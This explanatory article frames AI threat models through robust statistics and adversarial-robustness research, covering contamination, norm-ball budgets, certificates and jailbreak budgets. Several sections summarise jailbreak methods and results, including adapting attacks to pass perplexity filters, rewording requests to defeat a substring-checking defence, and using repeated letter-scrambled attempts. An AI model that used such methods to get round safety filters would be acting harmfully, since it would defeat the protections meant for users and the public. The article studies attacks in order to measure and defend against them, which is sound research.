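# Breakdown points and influence functions as a way to state AI threat models

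## Two ways to limit an attacker: how many items and how far

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Security engineers write one before they test a system, because calling a system secure is meaningless until someone specifies the attacker. The budget is the part of the threat model that limits how much the attacker may change.

Anyone who tests an AI system against an attacker sets a budget, or a limit on what the attacker can change, even if they don't realize it. For example, suppose a language model answers questions from ten web pages supplied by a search engine. One tester might let the attacker completely rewrite one page but no others, while another might let the attacker change a word or two on every page. Both limits are reasonable, and a system that holds up under one can fail under the other.

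Robust statistics, which studies what happens to a result when some of the data are wrong, has two standard measures that can describe such limits. The breakdown point is the share of the data that has to go bad before a result becomes worthless. The influence function is the rate at which a result moves when a vanishingly small share goes bad. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) reproduces a textbook page with a comparison that the statistician Peter Huber made in 1972, in which the influence function describes how a bridge responds to tiny disturbances and the breakdown point is the size of disturbance that brings it down.

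The founders of robust statistics had miscopied figures and faulty instruments in mind when they wrote about "contamination". The term can be reinterpreted as a limit on what an attacker can change, but no single work seems to do this for AI systems as a whole. Statisticians have done part of it. Loh's notes end with a chapter on an omniscient adversary who chooses which data to corrupt.

### Contaminated data

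Huber's model, from 1964, starts with a distribution F that produces clean observations. The contaminated distribution is

(1 − ε)F + εG

where G is any distribution at all and ε, the contamination fraction, is a number between 0 and 1. Each observation comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from G with probability ε. The budget caps the share of bad observations and puts no cap on how bad they are.

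In this model the number of bad observations is random. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states that the number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. With nine observations and ε = 0.1, most samples contain one bad observation or none, and about one sample in 1,100 contains five or more.

In the adversarial version that Loh describes, the attacker sees all n clean observations before choosing εn of them to overwrite. This attacker corrupts the same fraction of the data as random contamination does, but with much more knowledge. Loh warns that the older large-sample theory, including the part built on influence functions, does not apply here. For one much-studied task, estimating the centre of a normal distribution, the extra knowledge helps the attacker little. Some error of order ε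 is unavoidable even when the contamination is random, and a suitable kind of median keeps the error to that order against the adversary too, provided ε is small and the sample is large. This may not hold for other tasks, so a threat model has to state the attacker's knowledge as well as the budget.

### Nine numbers and their breakdown points

The sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 has a mean of 6 and a median of 6, the fifth number in order. Replacing the 10 with 1000 raises the mean to 116 but leaves the median at 6, because the fifth number is still 6. A replacement larger than 1000 would raise the mean further, without limit, and the median would still be 6.

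The finite-sample breakdown point quantifies this contrast. Its usual definition goes back to David Donoho and Huber in 1983. In the version given by Davies and Gather (2005) in *Breakdown and Groups*, an attacker can replace up to k of the n observations with any values, and the breakdown point is the smallest k/n that lets the attacker move the result arbitrarily far.

For the mean of the nine numbers, the breakdown point is 1/9, since one replacement is enough. For the median it is 5/9. Suppose the attacker changes 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1000. The sorted sample is now 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and four copies of 1000, so the median is the fifth number, 10. That is a poor answer, but it is still a number from the honest data. If the attacker also changes the 6 to 1000, the median becomes 1000, and he can make it any number he likes.

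Below, the breakdown point is always the smallest fraction that breaks the result. Loh instead defines it as the largest fraction that a result can tolerate, so the median of nine numbers gets 4/9 and the mean gets 0. The two conventions describe the same fact, and for large samples they agree, at one half for the median and zero for the mean. Frank Hampel introduced the idea, originally in its large-sample form, in a 1968 doctoral thesis, and defined it in a journal in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971).

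One half is also the highest possible breakdown point for any estimate of location that moves by c when all the data move by c, because once half the data have moved, no one can tell from the numbers alone which half was left unchanged. Suppose an attacker either raises five of ten numbers by c or lowers the other five by c. The two corrupted samples are identical except that one sits c higher than the other, so their estimates must differ by exactly c. At least one of them is therefore c/2 or more away from the original estimate, and the attacker can make c as large as they like.

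All of this assumes that the attacker can overwrite items, which many attackers can't. Someone who posts fake reviews can only add items, and someone who gets genuine reviews taken down can only remove them. For additions, *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* uses the fraction n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the number of clean observations and n₂ the number of outliers. If eight copies of 1000 are added to the nine numbers, the median is the ninth of seventeen, which is 10. With a ninth copy, the median falls halfway between 10 and 1000. So the median breaks under addition at 9/18, or one half. That is close to the 5/9 for overwriting, but the attacker needs nine planted items instead of five. A contamination fraction means little without the items, the total and the kind of change it refers to.

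Deleting the four largest numbers lowers both the mean and the median from 6 to 4, but no deletion can push either of them outside the range from 2 to 10. Neither therefore has a breakdown point under deletion in the classical sense, which requires an unbounded change. This is the first problem with the classical definition, since it doesn't count bounded shifts like this one.

### The influence function

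The breakdown point describes a catastrophe. For small amounts of contamination the standard tool is a derivative, and Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". Write T(F) for the result computed from the distribution F, and Δₓ for a distribution that puts all its weight on the single point x. The influence function of T at x is

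IF(x; T, F) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

The influence function at x is the change in the result when a share t of the data is moved to the point x, divided by t, as t shrinks to zero.

If F has mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − t)μ + tx. Subtracting μ and dividing by t gives the influence of x on the mean, x − μ. In the example μ is 6, so a point at 1000 has influence 994. Adding 1000 to the nine numbers makes t equal to 1/10, so the predicted shift is 994/10 = 99.4, and the mean actually moves from 6 to 105.4. The prediction is exact because the contaminated mean is linear in t.

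The median takes more work, and the derivation here follows Loh. The contaminated median is the number m at which the contaminated distribution reaches one half:

(1 − t)F(m) + t·[1 if x lies below m, otherwise 0] = 1/2

We differentiate with respect to t, set t to zero, and solve for the rate at which m changes. This rate is +1/(2f) if x lies above the median and −1/(2f) if it lies below, where f is the density of the clean data at the median, roughly how crowded the data are there. The rate depends on which side of the median x falls, but not on how far away it is.

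That is why the median's influence function is bounded and the mean's is not. An added observation shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from it, but shifts the median by the same amount whether the observation is 11 or a million. Nine separate numbers have no density, but spreading them evenly between 1.5 and 10.5 gives f = 1/9 and an influence of plus or minus 4.5. The formula then predicts that adding any number from 7 upwards shifts the median by 0.45. The actual shift is 0.5, which brings the median of the ten numbers to 6.5.

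The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all points x. It measures the most damage per unit of share that an attacker can do with one very small contribution. In the example, it is infinite for the mean and 4.5 for the median.

Both measures carry over to some trained models. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) studies neural networks that predict a number. When the noise in the data is normal, ordinary least-squares training has an unbounded influence function, and the predictions have a large-sample breakdown point of zero. Ghosh and Jana prove that a training loss that gives little weight to observations that are improbable under the model yields a bounded influence function and a breakdown point of 50 per cent against a broad class of contaminating distributions. The classical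 theory suits these networks unusually well because a predicted number, like a mean, can grow without bound.

### Between a nudge and a collapse

The influence function describes the effect of contamination close to zero, and the breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. Most attackers fall somewhere between the two. The maximum bias curve covers this range by giving, for each contamination fraction ε, the worst shift in the estimate that any contaminating distribution G can cause.

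Loh works out the curve for the median of a standard normal distribution, where the clean median is 0 and distances are measured in standard deviations. The worst G puts all its weight far out on one side. The contaminated median b then solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal observation falls below b, so b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The influence function approximates the same curve. *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) gives the expansion behind this approximation, which treats the result as changing linearly with the contamination. The worst shift is then ε times the gross-error sensitivity, which is about 1.253 for the median of normal data.

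| Contamination fraction ε | Worst shift of the median | Straight-line estimate, 1.253ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.313 |
| 0.40 | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.614 |

In a comment printed with Davies and Gather's paper, Hampel offers the rule of thumb that the straight line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the straight-line estimate is about 13 per cent too low at a quarter of the breakdown point (0.125) and 27 per cent too low at half (0.25), so "very accurate" overstates its accuracy here. The direction of the error matters more than its size, because a defender who relied on the straight line would underestimate the attacker, and by more as the attacker's budget grows. The same caution applies wherever people use influence as a shortcut, for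 instance to search for the few votes that would most change a ranking.

A high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error when contamination is below that point. For data in many dimensions, a simple estimator with a high breakdown point is the median of each coordinate taken separately. But Loh shows that its error under contamination can grow like ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions, while a more elaborate median due to John Tukey avoids the factor √d. With 10,000 dimensions, that factor is 100. However, Tukey's median is infeasible to compute in high dimensions. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* concludes that statisticians should study breakdown and accuracy together.

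### Results that cannot run to infinity

Under the classical definition, a system breaks down when an attacker can move its output arbitrarily far. This definition is not useful for most outputs of an AI system, because they are bounded. The probability that a message is spam lies between 0 and 1, an answer to a multiple-choice question is one of four letters, and an accuracy score cannot exceed 100 per cent. Even an attacker who controls every training example could not cause a breakdown in this sense.

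Statisticians know this problem well. Davies and Gather restrict their main definition to results whose possible values lie arbitrarily far apart, and the discussion of their paper includes many cases where the formal answer is absurd. Xuming He's simple example takes any estimate computed from n numbers and clips it to the range from −n to n. For the nine numbers, this means clipping the mean to the range from −9 to 9. The clipped mean never formally breaks down, even though replacing one number can still move it from 6 to either end of that range.

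In the same discussion, Hannu Oja gives an example of a statistic that stays finite but stops carrying any information about the data. When one observation goes to infinity, a classical measure of skewness (how lopsided a sample is) approaches (n − 2)²/(n − 1), whatever the other values are. For nine observations, this limit is 49/8.

Marusic and colleagues meet the same difficulty in Bayesian statistics, where the result is a distribution over possible answers and depends partly on a prior, the analyst's belief before seeing data. They find that with a robust loss and certain priors, whose tails fall off very fast, an attacker could move every data point without making the result arbitrarily bad. They rightly call this undesirable, because a result that can't be broken may depend little on the data.

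In comments on Davies and Gather, Xuming He suggests that a classifier has broken down when it becomes "no better than a random guess", and Marc Genton and André Lucas propose that an estimate has broken down when we can no longer learn anything from it about the clean data. By Genton and Lucas's standard, a chatbot has broken down completely if it gives the attacker's chosen answer whatever the honest documents contain, even though that answer is an ordinary sentence. Genton and Lucas do not themselves apply the standard to chatbots.

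### Replacing infinity with a line

A more practical fix is to choose a distance that matters and ask how many items must change to move the result that far. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines the threshold breakdown point for a shift η as the smallest fraction m/n such that changing m of the n observations can move the result by at least η. Letting η grow without limit gives the classical breakdown point.

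In the example, one replacement can move the median from 6 to 7 at most. Replacing the 2 and the 3 with 1000 makes the sorted sample begin 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, so the median becomes 8. A shift of 2 therefore takes two replacements, and the threshold breakdown point for that shift is 2/9. For the mean it is 1/9 whatever the shift, since a single replacement can move the mean by any amount.

One can also fix the number of changes and ask how much damage they can do. Ke and Avella Medina use "m-sensitivity" for the largest shift that an attacker can force by changing at most m observations. For the median of the nine numbers, it is 1, 2, 3 and 4 when m is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and infinite when m is 5 or more. This is the maximum bias curve again, computed for the actual sample instead of an idealised distribution.

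They also give a formula that shows where the numbers come from. Many estimates, including the mean and the median, are the point θ at which the pulls of all the observations cancel out. An observation at x has pull ψ(x − θ). For the mean, the pull is x − θ. For the median, it is +1 for an observation above θ, −1 for one below and 0 for one exactly at θ. The attacker can raise the estimate most by moving the m smallest observations to infinity. The estimate reaches θ + η if the pulls at that point, from moved and unmoved observations together, add up to zero or more.

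For the median with m = 2 and a target of 8, the remaining honest numbers are 4 to 10. The four below 8 contribute −4, the 8 contributes nothing, and the 9 and 10 contribute +2. The two planted numbers add another +2, so the total is zero and the attack succeeds. With m = 1, one more honest number below 8 remains, so the total is −5 + 2 + 1 = −2 and the attack fails. For the mean, the pull of a planted number has no limit, so the sum never prevents the attack.

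There is no exact formula for the threshold breakdown point of estimates that first measure the spread of the data and then use it to find the centre, because the attacker can corrupt both steps at once. Ke and Avella Medina instead find upper and lower bounds. They try particular patterns of corruption, and any pattern that works shows that the threshold breakdown point is no higher than the fraction of the data it corrupted. They prove the lower bound separately. The same logic applies to security testing in general, where a successful attack gives an upper bound on what a system can tolerate and only a proof can give a lower bound. A proof that no attack within a stated budget changes a given output is called a certificate.

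The idea of a threshold predates Ke and Avella Medina, who trace essentially the same quantity to 2020 work on differential privacy. That field studies how to publish results without exposing any one person's data, so it matters how many records would have to change before an answer changed. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* had already defined a δ-breakdown point in 2015, because some measures of error have a maximum. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) uses a threshold for rankings, since the distance between two rankings is also limited. It defines that distance as the number of pairs the two rankings put in opposite order, and breakdown at level δ means moving the consensus ranking by at least δ.

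The breakdown point also has a version for yes-or-no results. In 1996 Zhang asked how many observations would have to change before a significance test switched from "reject" to "accept" or back, and Ke and Avella Medina extend this to a wide range of tests. This is probably the closest counterpart in classical statistics to asking how many items an attacker must change to flip a model's answer.

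Two decades earlier, Davies and Gather objected to thresholds, writing that replacing infinity with some large number would lose the simplicity of the breakdown point. The objection is fair, because somebody has to choose η, and two people who choose differently will report different figures for the same system. The threshold breakdown point also depends on the particular data. Take the sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 17, 18, 19, 20. Its median is 6 and its classical breakdown point is 5/9, as before. But because of the gap between 6 and 17, one replacement can move the median to 17, so the threshold breakdown point for a shift of 2 falls from 2/9 to 1/9.

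That dependence is useful in a threat model, though, because the classical figure is the same for both samples even though an attacker would find one of them far easier to exploit. Hampel commented on the paper that "different needs require different definitions", and someone who wants to know whether three bad documents can change an answer needs the threshold.

### Counting changes and measuring distance

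So far, the limit has been on how many items the attacker may change. The main alternative in machine learning is a norm-ball budget, which limits how far the attacker may move a given input. The attacker may replace the input with any other within a fixed distance of it, measured by a chosen norm (a rule for measuring the length of a vector). Every part of the input may change, as long as the total change stays within that distance.

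A contamination budget, which limits how many items an attacker can change, also defines a ball. The Hamming distance between two datasets of the same size is the number of positions at which they differ. Ke and Avella Medina define their attacker's options as the Hamming ball of radius m around the data, which contains all datasets that differ from the original in at most m positions. Similarly, for whole distributions, *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (2024) writes contamination models as families of "contamination balls", with the contamination fraction as the radius in the standard case.

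A contamination budget limits how many items an attacker can change and usually applies to a dataset. A norm-ball budget limits how far the attacker can move something, usually a single input such as an image, though it can also apply to a dataset. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) describes both kinds of attacker at the dataset level. One corrupts a fraction ε of the data without restriction. The other may shift all of the data, as long as the average shift stays within a radius ρ.

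The nine numbers show how much depends on the choice. In the table, "no limit" means the attacker can move the result by any amount.

| What the attacker may do to the nine numbers | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one number | no limit | 1 |
| Replace two numbers | no limit | 2 |
| Replace five numbers | no limit | no limit |
| Add one number | no limit | 0.5 |
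| Remove one number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move every number by at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Move the numbers by 1 on average | 1 | 3.75 |

The median is clearly safer than the mean under a replacement budget, and the two are equally safe when the attacker may move every number by at most 1. In the last row, where the limit is an average shift of 1, the mean is safer. The attacker can then move the nine numbers by a total of 9. The mean shifts by 1 however he divides that total, but he can shift the median further by concentrating on the numbers that determine it. Raising 6, 7, 8 and 9 to 9.75 uses exactly 9 and moves the median, the standard example of a robust statistic, from 6 to 9.75, nearly four times as far as the mean.

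It makes little sense to call a method robust without saying what it is robust to. A guarantee under one limit doesn't carry over to the other, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Changing one of the nine numbers to a million is a change of only 1 in Hamming distance, but it is enormous in any norm. Changing all nine by a thousandth is tiny in any norm, but it is the largest possible change in Hamming distance.

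A real attacker may do both, and statisticians have begun to study the combination. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) adopts a model in which the attacker first shifts the data within a distance budget ρ and then replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary values. Such a threat model has two budgets, and setting either to zero gives one of the simpler attackers.

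## Norm balls for images, and why prompts do not fit them

The norm ball became the standard budget through research on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too slight for a person to see could make a neural network name the wrong object. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers had to limit the change, because if someone replaces the cat in a picture with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. They used distance from the original picture, which *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes as a proxy for looking the same.

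The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number, and the conventional limit is 8/255. Image files usually store colour values on a scale with 255 steps, so the attacker may change every number by up to eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the range. For the larger photographs in ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255.

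Other norms give other balls. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length. The so-called ℓ0 norm counts changed entries, so it is the Hamming distance again.

### Robust accuracy at 8/255

Results are comparable once everyone uses the same ball. The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every change inside the ball. No one can try every change, so testers run strong attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still gets right. A typical attack calculates whether raising or lowering each of the 3,072 numbers would increase the classifier's error. It moves every number a small step in that direction, brings any that are now more than 8/255 from their original values back within that limit, and repeats. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

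*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) tested an ordinary network that got 94.78 per cent of untouched CIFAR-10 pictures right, and none under attack. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures during training and train the network on the results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended classifiers that RobustBench listed for this budget. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44 per cent. The best reached 75.28 per cent under attack and 93.6 per cent on untouched pictures, compared with 99.5 per cent on untouched pictures for the best undefended classifier.

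These scores are upper bounds, as Salvatore and colleagues note, because a stronger attack might cause more misclassifications. For example, *MeanSparse* (2024), the paper behind the record-holding network, reports a score of 78.21 per cent for it under a different attack, about three points above its AutoAttack score.

More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted curves to the results. They used those curves to help train a larger network, which had their best score, 73.71 per cent. The curves level off near 90 per cent, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

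### A proof that covers a whole ball

A guarantee of robustness needs a proof, and a ball with a fixed radius defines the set of inputs the proof must cover. The best-known certification method is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019.

Smoothing builds a new classifier from any classifier f. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the class that f outputs most often. Let p_A be the probability that f outputs the leading class A on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it outputs the runner-up B.

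An attacker who adds a change of ℓ2 length r slides the whole cloud of noisy copies a distance r in one direction. How much A loses depends on where f answers A, and all we know about that region is that it holds a share p_A of the original cloud. So we assume the worst. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the region that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the slide and lies on the side that the cloud is leaving. Along the direction of the slide, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The boundary must therefore stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. After the slide, the probability of A is

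Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

The worst region for B lies on the side that the cloud is entering, and the probability of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r gives the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. No attacker can alter the answer with a change shorter than that, whatever f is. In practice, testers have to estimate p_A from samples. If f classifies all of a thousand noisy copies as A, testers can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least about 0.993, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to f.

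A certificate of radius 1.16 covers only part of the standard ball, because changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a length of (8/255) × √3072, about 1.74. It does cover every change of up to 5/255 per number. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers, the same radius doesn't cover even a change of 1/255 to all of them.

### Few pixels, changed without limit

Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the change has length √3, or about 1.73. The certificate just worked out therefore does not cover a black-to-white change in one of the image's 1,024 pixels.

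A patch attack exploits this. The attacker puts a sticker in front of the camera, or overwrites a small square of the picture, and can put anything inside it. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, turning a black square of 5 by 5 pixels white changes the picture by 8.66 in the ℓ2 norm, more than seven times the certified radius, and by the largest possible amount in the ℓ∞ norm, but it changes only 2.4 per cent of the pixels. This is much closer to Huber's contamination than to a norm ball. The items are the picture's 1,024 pixels, and the only added condition is that the bad pixels must be next to each other.

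*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) drops that last condition and lets the attacker pick any k pixels. On CIFAR-10, it allows changes to 5 or 10 pixels against an ordinary network and 20, about 2 per cent of the picture, against robust ones. Here too, the measured robustness depends on the attack used. Over all the CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded on 455 pictures where an existing one failed, and the existing one succeeded on 263 where the new one failed, so a tester who ran either alone would have overstated the networks' robustness.

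### A test problem or a portrait of attackers

The argument for the norm ball is that it poses a simple, exact problem that nobody has solved. Rando and colleagues call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient. A robust classifier must withstand tiny changes to an image, but one that does may still fail against a patch.

Salvatore and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a "warmup problem" for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems behave as people intend. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90 per cent confidence. They then measured in how many independent directions a large collection of such pictures varied. For an ordinary network, the figure was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. Nearly every picture is therefore close to one that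 the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a simplified geometric model, but it gives a reason to expect trouble well beyond CIFAR-10.

The budget is still useful wherever the input is an image. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the 8/255 limit to models that answer questions about images. Systems built on such models may accept an answer only when the model's confidence score is high. Changing the image while keeping the answer's wording fixed lowered the confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. In one test, where half the answers were wrong, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 per cent.

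However, the changes the ball allows are not always ones that a person would overlook. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled their best network and had three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classify them. Based on the answers, they counted 727 as invalid. In some of these the object had become unrecognisable, and in 39 per cent of them most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network. To get a perfect score, a network would have to give the original label even when the picture no longer shows that object. If people would get all the other test pictures right, human accuracy on the benchmark is about 90 per cent. Three people is a small panel, but the figure agrees with the level at which the fitted curves flatten out.

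Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, object that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. In their calculation, A is the accuracy of an ordinary model, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that attacks always fool the ordinary model and that the robust model handles them like any other input. If all errors are equally bad, robustness is worthwhile only when pA is greater than z. For an ordinary model with 95 per cent accuracy and one attack per hundred inputs, this means robustness must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

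The trade-off looks worse in Bunzel's figures, where the most robust classifier loses 5.9 points of accuracy and still fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures. Attacks would have to make up about 7 per cent of all inputs before it made fewer errors than a standard classifier. That threshold depends heavily on how much harm an attack does, and drops to about 0.8 per cent if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ this much, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't return it.

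They also accept that "lab" threat models are useful for finding out what models can do, and ask for a separate set closer to practice. That division seems right, because a score at 8/255 is good evidence about a training method but of little use for estimating a bank's losses.

### A prompt has no clean original

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with a crime. The attacker writes the prompt from scratch, so there is no original input to serve as the centre of a norm ball. Rando and colleagues trace this difference from images to the rule that the attacker is trying to break. An image has to stay recognisable because the right answer depends on what it shows, whereas the rule against harmful output is the same for every input, so the attacker can use any prompt. The attacker also has little reason to hide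 the attack. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observed in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people do not check prompts before they reach the model, so an attacker can send gibberish.

A contamination budget fares no better. If the item is the prompt, the attacker controls one out of one, and if the item is the word, they control every word. At a contamination fraction of 100 per cent even the median is worthless, because no honest data remain to outvote the attacker. Developers usually place instructions of their own in front of the user's text, out of the attacker's reach, but these are not a clean copy of the request. (A share of the input becomes meaningful again when a prompt mixes trusted and untrusted passages, as in question answering from retrieved documents.)

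Anyone who wants to compare jailbreaks therefore has to limit something else.

### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Measuring an attack this way still requires an original, but some attackers start from one. A malware writer, for example, has a working file and wants to change it just enough to evade a detector. In 2023 Zhuoqun Huang and colleagues developed edit-distance certificates for malware detectors, using random deletion instead of the random noise used in smoothing for images.

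In a simple version of the argument, a classifier deletes each word of a text with probability q, judges what remains, repeats this many times and returns the majority verdict. If an attacker has substituted r words, all of them are deleted with probability qʳ, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the leading verdict's share by at most 1 − qʳ. With q = 0.9 and a leading share of 0.99, six substitutions leave that share at 0.52 or more, but seven might bring it below one half, so the certificate covers six. To get this guarantee, the classifier must judge each text from about a tenth of its words.

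For jailbreaks, Kumar and colleagues built a defence with a guarantee against text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. As Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a second model checks every substring of the prompt. However much gibberish the attacker adds, the original request is still one of the substrings, so the defence is at least as reliable as the second model is at recognising that request. Schwinn and colleagues got past the defence by replacing the harmful words in the request with bland ones and using the gibberish to steer the answer. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the harmful request was fixed, and an attacker can rewrite it.

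### Limiting how strange the text may be

Many automatically generated jailbreaks contain gibberish, so one way to constrain attacks is to limit how unusual a prompt may be. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) used it to set the same limit for every model under attack. They counted how often each token (a word or piece of a word) follows each other token in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and computer code. The perplexity of an eight-token window is the geometric mean of 1/P over its seven neighbouring pairs, where P is the frequency with which the second token follows the first. A prompt is allowed if its windows score below 38,276, a limit that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text meets. The limit requires no original prompt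 for comparison because it measures closeness to ordinary text in general.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attack methods against ten openly available models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then with each method adapted to stay within it. The strongest method, a random search for a string of tokens to place after the request, had an average success rate of 89 per cent without the limit and 82 per cent within it. The average for a search guided by the model's gradients fell from 28 to 24 per cent. The limit did little to constrain the three methods designed to write fluent text, but they averaged only 10 to 22 per cent without it.

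A perplexity filter looked much stronger in 2023, when Jain and colleagues found that it caught practically every attack string and that an attacker who tried to keep perplexity low could no longer jailbreak the model. They did not recommend using it alone, since it also flagged about one normal prompt in ten. The adapted attacks of 2025 show that the filter looked strong because the attacks available in 2023 were weak.

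Tightening the limit makes attacks harder but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that only 95 per cent of ordinary text passed, they struggled to get the random search above 25 per cent success against Llama2-7b, compared with 63 per cent under the looser limit. Even the looser limit rejects a lot of text in some languages. It rejected 0.3 per cent of the harmful requests in English, 29 per cent of their German translations and 69 per cent of the Finnish ones. The Finnish was ordinary, but the filter's counts came from a collection meant to be English.

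### Counting attempts

A budget can also limit the attacker's effort without restricting the text. Jain and colleagues proposed counting how many times the attacker runs a model, and allowed 513,000 runs in their experiments. Attempts are the natural unit for someone using a commercial chatbot.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how success grows with the number of attempts. If one attempt at a given request succeeds with probability θ, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Some requests get through often and others hardly ever, so they let θ vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Averaged over requests, the share still unbroken after N attempts is approximately

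C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Setting this share equal to 1 − τ and solving for N gives N_τ, the number of attempts per request needed to reach a success rate τ:

N_τ ≈ (C/(1 − τ))^(1/α)

Suppose 100 attempts break 80 per cent of requests and α is 0.4. To reach 95 per cent, the unbroken share has to fall from 20 to 5 per cent, a factor of 4. That takes 4^2.5 = 32 times as many attempts, or 3,200.

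Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by randomly changing letters and capitals in 159 harmful requests. It took 484 attempts per request to break 95 per cent of them, and the method had predicted 466 from the first 200 attempts. A safety test that allows only one attempt can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, scrambling letters did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attack strings, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, scrambling had broken 92.6 per cent of requests and the trained model 75.2 per cent.

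One weakness is the judge, the program that decides whether an answer is harmful. Counting an attack as successful if any of N answers is judged harmful gives the judge N chances to make a mistake. Feng and colleagues use two judges. Boreiko and colleagues checked one of them against human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of harmless answers. If these errors were independent, it would flag at least one of a hundred harmless answers 98 per cent of the time. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, so the effect should be smaller, but it still makes models look easier to break than they are.

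N_τ closely resembles the threshold breakdown point, since both give the smallest count needed to push a result past a stated threshold. But N_τ can't be turned into a fraction, because attempts have no natural total. It also depends on the method of attack. The 484 attempts are for scrambling letters, while the trained attacker broke 94 per cent of requests against the same Llama model within 20 attempts.

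## A model leaderboard that a few votes can change

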